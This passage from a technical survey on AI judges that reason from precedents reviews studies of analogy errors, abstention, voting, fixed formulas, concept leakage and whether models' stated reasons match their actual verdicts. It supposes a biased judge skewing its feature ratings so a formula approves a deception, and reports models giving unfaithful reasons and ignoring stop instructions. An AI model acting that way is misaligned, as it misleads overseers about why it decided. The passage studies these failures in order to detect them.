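It is also hard to tell whether a model has recognised a feature or just its usual wording. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, trained simple classifiers to detect all 26 trade secret factors from the internal activity of three small models. The classifiers ranked passages with a factor above those without it almost perfectly. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show whether the models represent the legal factor or only its wording. A better test would use passages with similar wording but different factors. Two of the 26 factors would suit this test, because one applies when the information *could* be learned by taking the product apart and the other when the defendant actually learned it that way.

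### Accepting a precedent that doesn't fit

Asking an AI judge to compare a new case with precedents implies that at least one of the precedents is relevant. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), a similar hint made GPT-4 accept almost any analogy.

The experiment compared 199 business students with 60 runs of the GPT-4 version available in September 2024. Both the students and GPT-4 read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams from different angles, which spares the healthy tissue around it. In the other, shipwrecked sailors praise dolphins for pushing them to shore, but the dolphins pushed people in all directions and only those pushed to shore returned to tell the story.

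Each participant then received one of two business problems. In one, a factory needed more supplies than either road or rail could carry alone. The beams are the right analogy, because the factory can split its supplies between several routes. In the other, a voluntary training course had excellent results among those who finished it but failed when the company made it compulsory. The dolphin story is the right analogy for this problem, because the people who disliked the voluntary course had dropped out.

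Some participants received a hint that they could use one of the stories. The table shows how often they then reported using each kind.

| | Used the right story | Used the wrong story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Students | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 |

GPT-4 never missed the right analogy, but it also used the wrong one in all but one run. The students missed the right story about two-thirds of the time and were much less likely to use the wrong one. Most of GPT-4's false analogies relied on surface features. For the factory by the sea, for example, it suggested underwater drones inspired by the dolphins. When the students drew false analogies, they more often misapplied a story's underlying logic.

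With a hint, GPT-4 solved the problem in all 30 runs despite the wrong analogies, while only 21 of the 92 students solved it. Puranam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have mentioned the second story only because the hint mentioned it, which they call a "demand effect". That would be harmless in brainstorming, but an AI judge that treats a precedent as relevant because it appears in the prompt could adopt the wrong verdict. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed that current models recognise parallels far better, but those models had to rate the parallels and could give a low score.

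Explicit permission to reject every precedent is an obvious precaution, but it didn't work well on models from the same period. Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, had eight models write legal arguments in three steps:

1. The plaintiff cites a precedent that shares factors with the current case.
2. The defendant points out distinctions from that precedent and cites another one with the opposite outcome.
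3. The plaintiff points out distinctions from the defendant's precedent.

The cases were again lists of factors, this time about 12 per case, and each test used 30 sets of three cases. GPT-4.1 read the arguments and recorded which factors they attributed to each case. If *N* is the total number of factors in the three cases, *H* the number that the argument invented or assigned to the wrong case, and *U* the number that it mentioned correctly, the two scores are

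accuracy = 1 − *H*/*N* and use of factors = *U*/*N*

On the two tests where an argument was possible, accuracy ranged from 90% to over 99%. Use of factors ranged from 42% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for GPT-4o. Models rarely made up facts but often left out real ones. In one argument, Llama 3 8B didn't mention that an employee had taken development materials, a factor the current case shared with the plaintiff's precedent.

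The second score probably exaggerates the problem because it counts every factor in all three cases, including any that a good argument would not need to include. The models without built-in reasoning were also limited to 500 tokens, which is tight for an argument about some 36 factors.

In the third test, the current case shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt included an instruction to write a set phrase and stop in such cases. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 cases, Llama 3 70B stopped once, and three of the eight models never stopped. Most of the arguments written despite this instruction cited real factors, so a check for invented facts would not have caught them. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no shared factors, then wrongly claimed that two were shared.

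Small models from 2026 still have this problem. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and asked which of several short statements described that case's holding (the point of law it decided). For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

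Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o mini) of those passages, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81%. These were mostly cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do much better. But a developer who needs many thousands of verdicts for training may well choose a cheap judge.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it also rejected the right one in 26% of the passages that contained it. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, but the share that people would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. An AI judge could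 likewise send a case to a person whenever two models disagree about which precedent applies.

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) used the three-step argument, in which models argue both sides, to reach decisions. The extra steps didn't seem to improve the models' reasoning, but they did change the mix of errors. Wrong "no" answers made up 66% of the errors with the three-step method, compared with 82% for a single model. A developer who adds such a debate should check which kind of mistake becomes more common.

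Code that compares feature lists can easily reject every precedent. Before the judge sees a precedent's verdict, the program can mark that precedent as unsuitable if the new case shares no features with it or has a significant distinction from it.

### Complete tables and undecided cases

A table with one row per named feature is a good remedy for omissions like those in the three-step arguments. An omitted feature leaves an empty cell, which a program can detect, and the judge has to fill in the rows that count against its preferred precedent as well as those that support it. The table covers only the named features, so it can look complete when a deciding feature is missing.

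Even a complete and accurate table may not settle the case. Suppose the patient is in pain and asks the nurse to tell his family he is comfortable, because he doesn't want them to worry. The message is false, and the person most affected agrees to it. Precedent A also involved agreement, but the message was true. In precedent B the message was false, but the tenant hadn't agreed to be misled. If honesty and consent are separate concerns, the new case differs significantly from both precedents.

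The definition of significance can't break the tie, because it covers only whether the other case has a substitute for a feature, not how much the feature matters. The strong and weak links in the hierarchy don't help either, since they describe only how well a feature supports a concern. Someone has to decide whether honesty matters more than consent, either by ranking the two concerns or by adding a precedent in which they conflict.

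## Turning the comparison into a verdict

Once the comparison is complete, a developer can let the judge decide freely, make it adopt the verdict of the precedents it accepts, let the precedents vote, or have a program apply a formula to the features. For the nurse's false message, the last three methods all give the right verdict if they rely only on truth and agreement. They give different results when one feature is favourable and the other isn't:

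| Method | False, and the patient objects | False, but the patient asked for it | True, but the patient wants it kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides freely | either | either | either |
| Accepted precedents bind | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Precedents vote | unacceptable | goes to a person | goes to a person |
| Formula that requires both features | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
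| Formula with weights 3 and 2 | unacceptable (−5) | unacceptable (−1) | acceptable (+1) |

In the binding row, the judge accepts only B in the first case and both precedents in the other two. A tie goes to the precedent with the most similar text, as in *Case Law Grounding*. Precedent A wins these ties because it also involves a nurse and a patient, so a surface feature decides both of the harder cases. In the voting row, a precedent counts as a vote only if it matches the new case on both truth and agreement.

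The vote also depends on which features the system compares. If it compared all five features from the original table and let a precedent vote if it matched on at least three, only A would vote on the nurse's false message, and the verdict would be "acceptable".

### Binding the judge to the precedents it accepts

The 2025 version of *Case Law Grounding* tested whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules. Participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, or rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-4 did the same tasks. The correct answers were the moderators' actual decisions for the comments and the average ratings of particular groups of people for the posts.

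The method had three steps:

1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one.
2. The person or model marked each case as applying or not applying, without giving a reason.
3. The most common verdict among the accepted cases became the decision.

For comparison, other participants and the same model used the community's guidelines or the instructions for rating toxicity. Participants who saw past cases also made their own final decision, which didn't have to follow the cases they had accepted. The table shows the gains over written rules in percentage points.

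| Group | People, bound by precedents | People, deciding freely | Model, bound by precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | not significant | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | not significant | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | not significant | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | not significant | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 20.0 | 10.6 (not significant) |

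In the first four groups, people who saw the precedents but could decide freely did not do detectably better than people given written rules. This suggests that people gained from having to follow the precedents, and that reading them wasn't enough. But the samples were small. Each participant judged ten cases, and the Coronavirus result for people rests on a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang also compared each method with the written rules and didn't directly compare having to follow precedents with deciding freely.

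The pattern reversed for AmItheAsshole, where users ask for opinions on their personal conflicts. People did much better than the rules when they decided freely, but not when the precedents bound them. The researchers suspect this is partly because the community is lenient about ambiguous comments. This task is also the closest of the five to moral judgment, so binding may not help an AI judge with moral cases.

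The researchers didn't test free decisions with the language model, because the retrieved cases wouldn't all fit in its prompt. Far more than 15 short comments fit in a current model's prompt, so this experiment would be easy to run.

The study didn't test annotations either. Each past case came only with its decision, and the model's instructions defined a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". Precedent A would easily qualify under that definition. People received a stricter one, which required the past case to support a similar decision because its circumstances were substantially similar.

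Binding also has no effect until the judge has accepted a precedent. The judge saw each precedent's verdict while considering whether the case was relevant, so it could accept A and reject B if it was inclined to approve the nurse's message. If it rejected every precedent, the method treated this as a tie and adopted the verdict of the most similar case. A developer could hide the verdicts until the judge has chosen which precedents to accept, and send the new case to a person if it accepts none.

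Research in AI and law has more often dealt with the opposite problem, that judges can too easily avoid following a precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, about 67 million, so a judge can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a new case. Requiring the distinction to be significant rules out some of these. The paper also recommends applying precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. If the patient asked the nurse to lie, B would count against the message on honesty and A would count for it on consent. The developer would still need a rule for combining the two.

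### Letting precedents vote

In *Case Law Grounding*, the judge chooses which precedents count. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system in which a program chooses them by measuring similarity. They built it at Xiaohongshu, which runs the social media platform RedNote.

Each case in the system's library contains the original post, a structured description, a numerical representation of that description, a risk label, a rationale for the label, and a similarity threshold. The description quotes six to eight suspicious passages, summarises the main claim, and names the topic, subtopic and type of expression. A model called NoteCap, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, writes the description.

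The system describes a new post in the same way and retrieves the 16 most similar cases. If *sᵢ* is the similarity between the new post and case *i*, and *τᵢ* is that case's threshold, the case votes for its own label when

*sᵢ* ≥ *τᵢ*

The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its similarity threshold, the post goes to a person. Lu and colleagues set the thresholds by testing how many violations different values caught and how many false alarms they raised. Cases whose risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts.

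The main test used posts about conflict between men and women, with four risk levels. The table shows average precision (of the posts given a label, the share that deserve it) and recall (of the posts that deserve a label, the share that get it), before and after a policy change that altered 20% of the labels.

| System | Before: precision / recall | After: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
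| Trained classifier with retrieved examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw adapted without retraining because moderators revised the labels on its precedents. This saves computing and engineering work, but people still have to find and relabel the affected cases.

A further experiment tested the structured descriptions on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. The system classified 66.7% correctly when it compared the original text, 73.5% when it compared ordinary summaries, and 86.6% when it compared NoteCap's descriptions. Describing cases by their relevant features seems to improve the choice of precedents. However, NoteCap was specially trained, unlike the model that wrote the summaries, so the structure may not explain the whole gain.

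When GPT-6.1 Sol filled in the same fields without that training, the system recognised 86.2% of safe posts and 92.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 89.0% and 94.9% for NoteCap. This suggests that the training adds fairly little once the structure is in place. But this comparison used the same posts as the threshold setting, which probably inflated all the scores.

The rationales don't influence the vote, so the experiments don't show whether explaining a precedent improves the verdict. The system stores the rationales so that people can check its decisions.

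Voting also requires a large and varied library. The system's F1 score was 83.8 with 40,000 cases and 64.0 with 1,000. With 40,000 cases, the score fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. A file of moral precedents may hold only a few dozen cases. Ten slightly different copies of A could also outvote B, regardless of the notes attached to them.

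### Applying a fixed formula

With a formula, the developer decides in advance how the features combine. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on a German law against inciting hatred. In simplified form, a post is illegal if

(it incites hatred **or** calls for violence) **and** it targets a protected group **and** it is likely to disturb the public peace

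In one version, a model answered yes or no for each element and a program computed the verdict. In the other, the model received the same definitions and logic as written instructions, reasoned through the elements and gave the verdict itself. The table shows the results on 868 posts.

| Model | Program decides: precision / recall | Model decides: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% / 89% | 49% / 69% |
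| GPT-4o | 83% / 84% | 34% / 99% |
| o1 | 80% / 82% | 36% / 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% / 91% | 37% / 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% / 50% | 37% / 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% / 14% | 29% / 100% |

When the models decided for themselves, most of the posts they flagged were legal. Von Cossel attributes this to models confusing offensive posts with illegal ones. For example, some models flagged Holocaust denial, which a different part of the law covers. An AI judge could similarly go through the features of the nurse's request and then decide based on its general impression of nurses.

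The formula made some models miss far more violations, because one wrong "no" on a required element leads to a verdict that the post is legal. If a model recognises each of three required elements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds only 73% of violations (0.9³). In the nurse case, requiring both truth and agreement has the opposite effect, because one wrong "no" blocks a harmless message, while the nurse's original message passes only if the judge gets both features wrong. This bias is sensible if approving a deception is worse than blocking a harmless message.

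The size of the improvement is uncertain. The correct labels came from applying a formula to annotators' answers about 15 elements, which favours a method that works the same way. The program's version also asked about the elements separately, so the formula wasn't the only difference. On 102 posts labelled by an expert, GPT-4o's precision was 62% with the formula and 29% without it, but only nine of those posts were illegal. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which shares its name with the method.

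A formula can't correct errors in the features it is given. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a program that applies a Dutch rule letting an insolvency practitioner reverse transactions that harmed creditors. Language models filled in the program's yes-or-no inputs, using retrieved court judgments for the vaguer ones. The program reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten difficult cases, and retrieving more judgments made almost no difference.

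The main problem was deciding whether people knew that a transaction would harm creditors. F1 on these inputs was 10 to 25 out of 100, compared with more than 80 on whether the transaction was voluntary. In one case, all three models found that the debtor's knowledge was unproven, so the program gave the wrong verdict. The court had treated the knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, which was hard to infer from the facts the models received.

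A formula doesn't settle disagreements about what a precedent means either. In another case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited the same judgment but reached opposite conclusions on whether creditors had suffered harm. Gemini treated the judgment as analogous, while GPT-5.5 distinguished it. The formula moved their disagreement from the verdict to one of the inputs, where someone checking the decision could at least find it.

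The models' explanations could also differ from the program's reasoning. One explanation wrongly placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The program calculated the dates correctly and rejected the point, but the explanation stayed the same. A developer who uses a formula should generate the explanation from the formula's inputs and result.

### Learning the weights

Instead of choosing the weights, a developer can learn them from decided cases. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LePREC*, did this to predict whether a proposed legal issue was relevant to a Malaysian contract case. GPT-4o wrote 2,486 yes-or-no questions, and a smaller model, Phi-4, estimated the probability *pⱼ* that the answer to each was yes. A simple statistical model then learned a weight *wⱼ* for each question from experts' decisions. It calculated

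score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₂₄₈₆*p*₂₄₈₆

and called the issue relevant if the score was positive.

This method reached an F1 score of about 80. GPT-4o scored 58 when asked for a verdict directly, and the best direct method scored 64. However, the formula had learned from the experts' decisions, while GPT-4o had received only their definition of relevance. The comparison shows that features and labelled cases work well together, but not how much the formula contributes by itself.

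The learned weights are a poor guide to why the experts decided as they did. Wang and colleagues ran a method that keeps only the most useful questions on five different portions of the data. At most 0.53% of the questions were kept all five times at any setting, although the resulting models had similar accuracy. Many questions overlapped, so the method could replace one with another. The same could happen with precedents. If nearly every false message also lacked consent, a formula might put all the weight on either feature.

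Even the paper's worked example is hard to interpret. The issue was whether an insurance policy covered a fire, and the largest contribution, −0.211, came from a "no" to the question of whether the issue was within the court's jurisdiction. In the formula above, a confident "no" has a probability near zero, so it should contribute almost nothing. Anyone presenting such weights as reasons needs to explain how the answers were coded.

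Two practising experts also reviewed 50 of the questions. A Chinese lawyer found they closely matched natural legal reasoning, while an Australian law professor rated the match 2 out of 5 because lawyers don't work through a fixed list. Both thought the questions covered the important considerations well. A long list may therefore be more useful for avoiding omissions than for describing how people decide.

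Precedents A and B are too few to determine the weights. Wang and colleagues had more than a thousand labelled examples. With a small file of precedents, it makes more sense for people to set the rule and test it on conflict cases.

### When only the listed features can count

Like the formulas above, concept bottleneck models produce a final output that depends on the input only through predicted concepts, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines them. These models are a type of neural network used for tasks such as classifying images. A model might first predict whether a bird has a red wing and a curved beak, then name the species from those predictions alone.

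An AI judge has such a bottleneck if a program computes the verdict from "message true: no" and "patient agrees: no" without receiving the case text. Those two answers then fully determine the verdict, so the word "nurse" can't affect the final step. Locking the evidence doesn't guarantee this if the judge can still decide freely afterward.

The drawback is that the program ignores everything not on the list. Suppose the nurse's message is true and the patient agrees to it, but it also reveals another patient's diagnosis. Both listed features favour sending the message, so the program approves it. A judge that reread the whole case might detect the problem.

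*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses networks with such a second route from the input to the answer, called a bypass. Removing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy, but keeping it lets unlisted features influence the answer. A developer can avoid this choice by asking the judge to name any important feature missing from the list and sending the case to a person if the judge names one.

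A more subtle problem is leakage, in which the value of a feature carries information that doesn't belong to that feature. *In Defense of Information Leakage* defines one form of it mathematically. If *C* is a feature's true value, *Ĉ* the value the model gives it, and *Y* the correct verdict, there is leakage when

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *I* measures how much you can learn about one quantity from the other. You can therefore learn more about the verdict from the model's version of the feature than from the real feature. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model raised its score for the correct answer, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

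An AI judge could do something similar by skewing its ratings, so that its bias decides the case even though the program uses only the listed features. Suppose the judge rates truth and agreement from −1 to +1, and the program multiplies truth by 3 and agreement by 2, then adds the results. Honest ratings for the nurse's false message are −1 and −1, for a score of −5. If the judge is biased in the nurse's favour, it might rate the message as somewhat true (+0.4), because the patient is comfortable at times, and agreement as doubtful (−0.5). The score becomes 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = +0.2, and the message passes.

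Allowing only yes-or-no answers leaves less room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that round each predicted concept to yes or no before computing the answer. Rounding can reduce accuracy, and LePREC did better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probabilities contain important information, but some of that information could be leakage. Even with rounding, a judge can simply answer "yes" when asked whether the message is true, though requiring a quotation makes such an answer easier to catch.

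The choice of evidence can also reveal a verdict. NoteCap selects passages by how relevant they seem to a possible violation, so a description full of alarming quotations already suggests the label. This selection may help CaseLaw moderate posts accurately, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what decided each case.

Leakage doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, so a developer has to look for it separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* describes a test that uses only concepts known to be irrelevant and measures how well they predict the answer. A developer could ask an AI judge an irrelevant question, such as whether the message mentions a time of day. If the judge's answers predict the verdict better than the true answers do, its opinion is probably leaking into its answers.

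The developer can also have people answer the feature questions for a sample of cases. When people agree that a message is false, the judge should answer "false" whoever makes the request. If most of its wrong answers on these messages concern nurses, the surface feature is affecting the extraction step.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that the features determine the verdict. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept-based network, and the one with the least leakage predicted the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. An AI judge that wrote accurate notes and then ignored them would also pass a leakage test. Having a program compute the verdict rules out that failure, but the developer still has to check the answers the program receives.

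## Comparing stated reasons with the pattern of a judge's verdicts

The pattern across several hundred verdicts can show which feature determined them, even when no single verdict can. Suppose a judge rejects a landlord's false letter to a tenant and explains that it would mislead the tenant. If the same judge rejects true letters from landlords and approves false messages from nurses, its explanation probably isn't faithful.

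### Fitting a model to the verdicts

A developer can check this in four steps:

1. Collect the judge's verdict and main reason on several hundred cases in which the features vary independently of each other.
2. Fit a simple statistical model, called a logistic regression, to most of the verdicts.
3. Check that the model predicts the judge's verdicts on the remaining cases.
4. In each of those cases, find the feature that contributes most to the verdict and compare it with the one the judge named.

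The model has the form

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *βₖxₖ*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge answers "acceptable", *xⱼ* is +1 if the case has feature *j* and −1 if it doesn't, and *β* are the weights that best fit the verdicts. Feature *j* contributes *βⱼxⱼ*, and a positive total predicts "acceptable". The weights below are invented, with *β*₀ = 0.

| Feature | Weight | Landlord's false letter | Nurse's false message |
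|---|---|---|---|
| The message is true | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The person most affected agrees | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| A nurse makes the request | 1.8 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Total | | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| Predicted chance of "acceptable" | | 4% | 60% |

The judge is right to reject the landlord's letter. Its stated reason was that the letter was false, but the requester's job contributed most to the verdict. The same weight on the requester's job then leads the judge to approve the nurse's message.

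The fit can only measure the influence of features that the developer included. If the developer leaves out the requester's job, and nurses' messages are usually true, the fit will attribute the influence of being a nurse to truth. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) avoided such overlaps by randomising the attributes of job candidates, so each weight estimates an attribute's causal effect on the score. A weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in Gemini 2.0's scores.

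The size of a contribution also depends on the point of comparison. If "no" counted as 0 instead of −1, all three features of the landlord's letter would contribute nothing, so the formula couldn't single one out. This problem doesn't arise when a model chooses between two options, because each contribution then measures a difference between them.

### Predictable choices, less reliable reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran this test on choices between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The choices concerned drugs, public policy or software. The drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years.

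Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit the weights and another 100 to test them. They showed each problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the two options, and sampled three answers to each version. The models answered in one line with their choice and the single most important attribute. The researchers fitted separate weights for each theme and each of eight model settings (four model families, each with and without thinking).

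The fitted models predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The choices therefore followed a pattern specific to each model. But the attribute a model named matched the one with the largest inferred contribution only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from naming an attribute at random.

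The table shows how often they matched, without and with thinking.

| Model | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67% / 72% | 80% / 85% | 62% / 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% / 60% | 55% / 75% | 37% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% / 63% | 70% / 79% | 59% / 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 42% | 66% / 46% | 50% / 43% |
| All settings | 57% | 70% | 56% |

Thinking improved the match between stated reasons and fitted weights in all nine comparisons for the GPT-5 and Qwen models, even though the GPT-5 models only went from minimal to low reasoning effort. It worsened the match for Ministral, but that comparison used two differently trained versions of the model. The fitted weights also predicted only about 65% of the thinking version's choices, so they are a poor standard for judging its reasons.

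With thinking turned off, GPT-5 nano often gave reasons that did not match the pattern of its software choices. Those choices were among the most predictable in the experiment, at 86.5%, but it named the inferred attribute only 37% of the time.

Asking about each attribute separately didn't help overall. In a fresh conversation, the models scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time. These scores were more repeatable than the named attributes, so a developer shouldn't treat a judge's repeating the same reason as evidence that the reason is faithful.

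One source of error seems to be that the models partly scored how important an attribute is in general. In three of the eight settings, they gave positive scores to nearly 90% of attributes on which the two options were equal, even though those attributes couldn't have decided the choice. An AI judge might similarly cite honesty because honesty usually matters, even if something else determined its verdict.

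In two control experiments, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers, so they weren't naming attributes at random. But it also made the largest inferred contribution in fewer than 2% of cases, so the controls don't show whether a model would name an irrelevant attribute that did influence it.

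### Is the fitted model a fair standard?

The fitted model is itself an approximation, so a mismatch may be its error and not the judge's. Freedman and Toni accept that it doesn't give direct access to the truth, and they tested whether their result depended on it:

- **Other formulas.** One alternative gave separate weights to one-step and two-step differences, and another estimated a probability for each exact combination of differences. The match stayed between 60% and 61%.
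- **Close calls.** In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the inferred one 42% of the time. Where they were furthest apart, it differed 11% of the time.
- **A different task.** Two models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, described by six attributes. The fit predicted 85% and 89% of their choices, and the named attribute matched 64% and 56% of the time.
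- **Removing attributes.** In 314 cases of mismatch, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice more often than removing the named one (59% against 36%).

These checks support the finding that stated reasons are less reliable than choices are predictable, but the 61% match rate exaggerates the problem. It compares the stated reason with the attribute that best supports the *predicted* choice, even when the model chose the other option. This happened in 19.6% of cases, and any stated attribute that supported the actual choice then counted as a mismatch. If none of these cases matched, the match rate in the remaining cases was about 76% (61.0 ÷ 80.4). The analysis of close calls used the actual choice instead, so its 11% is the best evidence of clearly wrong reasons.

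The models were also small, and the one-line format left no room to say that two attributes mattered about equally. Current judges may do better. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models could accurately describe the weights they had learned to give different attributes, and that training improved these descriptions, including for other kinds of decision. But a model that knows its general priorities could still be wrong about what decided a particular case.

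A judge's stated reasons may omit the feature a developer most wants to find. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the attributes models mentioned were broadly the ones that influenced their choice of hotel, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, found that models' stated weights diverged from their fitted weights on protected attributes (personal status and sex, and being a foreign worker).

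### Whether verdicts follow the judge's own notes

A developer can also fit the model to the judge's own answers about features instead of the true ones. This tests whether a judge that saves notes then uses them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures something similar, the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its scores on separate criteria explain. This share ranged from 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 74% for GPT-4o mini. A low share means that the verdicts depend on something else or are partly random. A high share is weaker evidence than it seems that the judge used its scores, because the verdict may have influenced them.

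*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or empathy. *JudgeProfile* asked every question with the responses in both orders, counted an answer only if it stayed the same, and then fitted 87 weights to each judge's choices. For the 19 judges in this part of the analysis, the weights predicted about 82% of choices on pairs left out of the fit.

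The table shows the average size of some weights across all 21 judges, where 1 is the average for all attributes. It also shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute when they preferred different responses.

| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement despite different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 91.5% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.9 | 66.0% |
| Quality of the strategy | 3.0 | 68.4% |
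| Meeting constraints | 2.5 | 70.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.3 | 89.2% |
| Following instructions | 2.3 | 74.6% |
| Length | 0.8 | 92.5% |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 84.5% |

Averages hide differences between judges. When Cao and colleagues fitted every judge's choices to the same majority answers about attributes, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. For Gemma 3 27B, empathy had more weight than correctness. A judge with Gemma's weights might favour a comforting lie to the patient's family even after correctly noting that it is false.

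An attribute can have a large weight and still decide few cases. Harmfulness has the largest weight, but the judges gave a consistent answer about which response was more harmful in only about 13% of pairs. Overlapping attributes can also share their influence. Depth has the lowest weight of the 87 attributes, perhaps because "explanatory depth" and "detail level" are also on the list. Cao and colleagues stress that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

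The paper concludes that judges often disagree about priorities while agreeing about the responses themselves. Even when their overall choices differed, 19 of the judges agreed 85.9% of the time across all attributes. But they agreed much less on correctness, so some of their disagreement is probably about facts. Both judges in a pair gave a consistent answer about correctness in only about 10% of the cases where their choices differed.

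### Steering a judge by its weights

If a judge describes the cases accurately but weighs them badly, a developer can keep its descriptions and replace its weights. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels from people, other models or benchmarks, depending on the dataset. Average agreement with these labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset raised the average gain because its labels could nearly be predicted from style alone. Without that dataset, the gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

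Describing the desired priorities in the prompt was less effective than fitting new weights. For four judges, the researchers wrote a scoring guide based on the six attributes with the largest weights. The guide raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while fitting new weights to the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points. Fitting weights also did better than fine-tuning for all four judges when each dataset had only 256 labels, though fine-tuning did better for three of them with all the training data.

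The scoring guide didn't always change the judge's priorities as intended. The fitted weights became more similar to the target weights for three of the four judges, but less similar for the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, even though its agreement with the labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. Precedent annotations could also raise agreement without changing the judge's priorities as intended, so a developer who adds them should refit the weights afterward to check that the judge relies on the annotated features.

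Fitting new weights doesn't change the judge itself, so a judge that still gives its own verdicts will keep its old priorities.

### Reasons that support a wrong verdict

A much easier check is to read the judge's reason and see whether it supports the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows why passing this check proves little. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason before each verdict. A program that estimates whether one text implies another then classified each reason by the verdict it supported.

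When a judge's verdict differed from the human annotator's, the judge's stated reason supported its own verdict 65.8% of the time and the human verdict 17% to 18% of the time. The pattern weakened but remained when the researchers hid phrases that openly stated a preference, with 59.0% of reasons supporting the judge's verdict and 22.5% supporting the human one.

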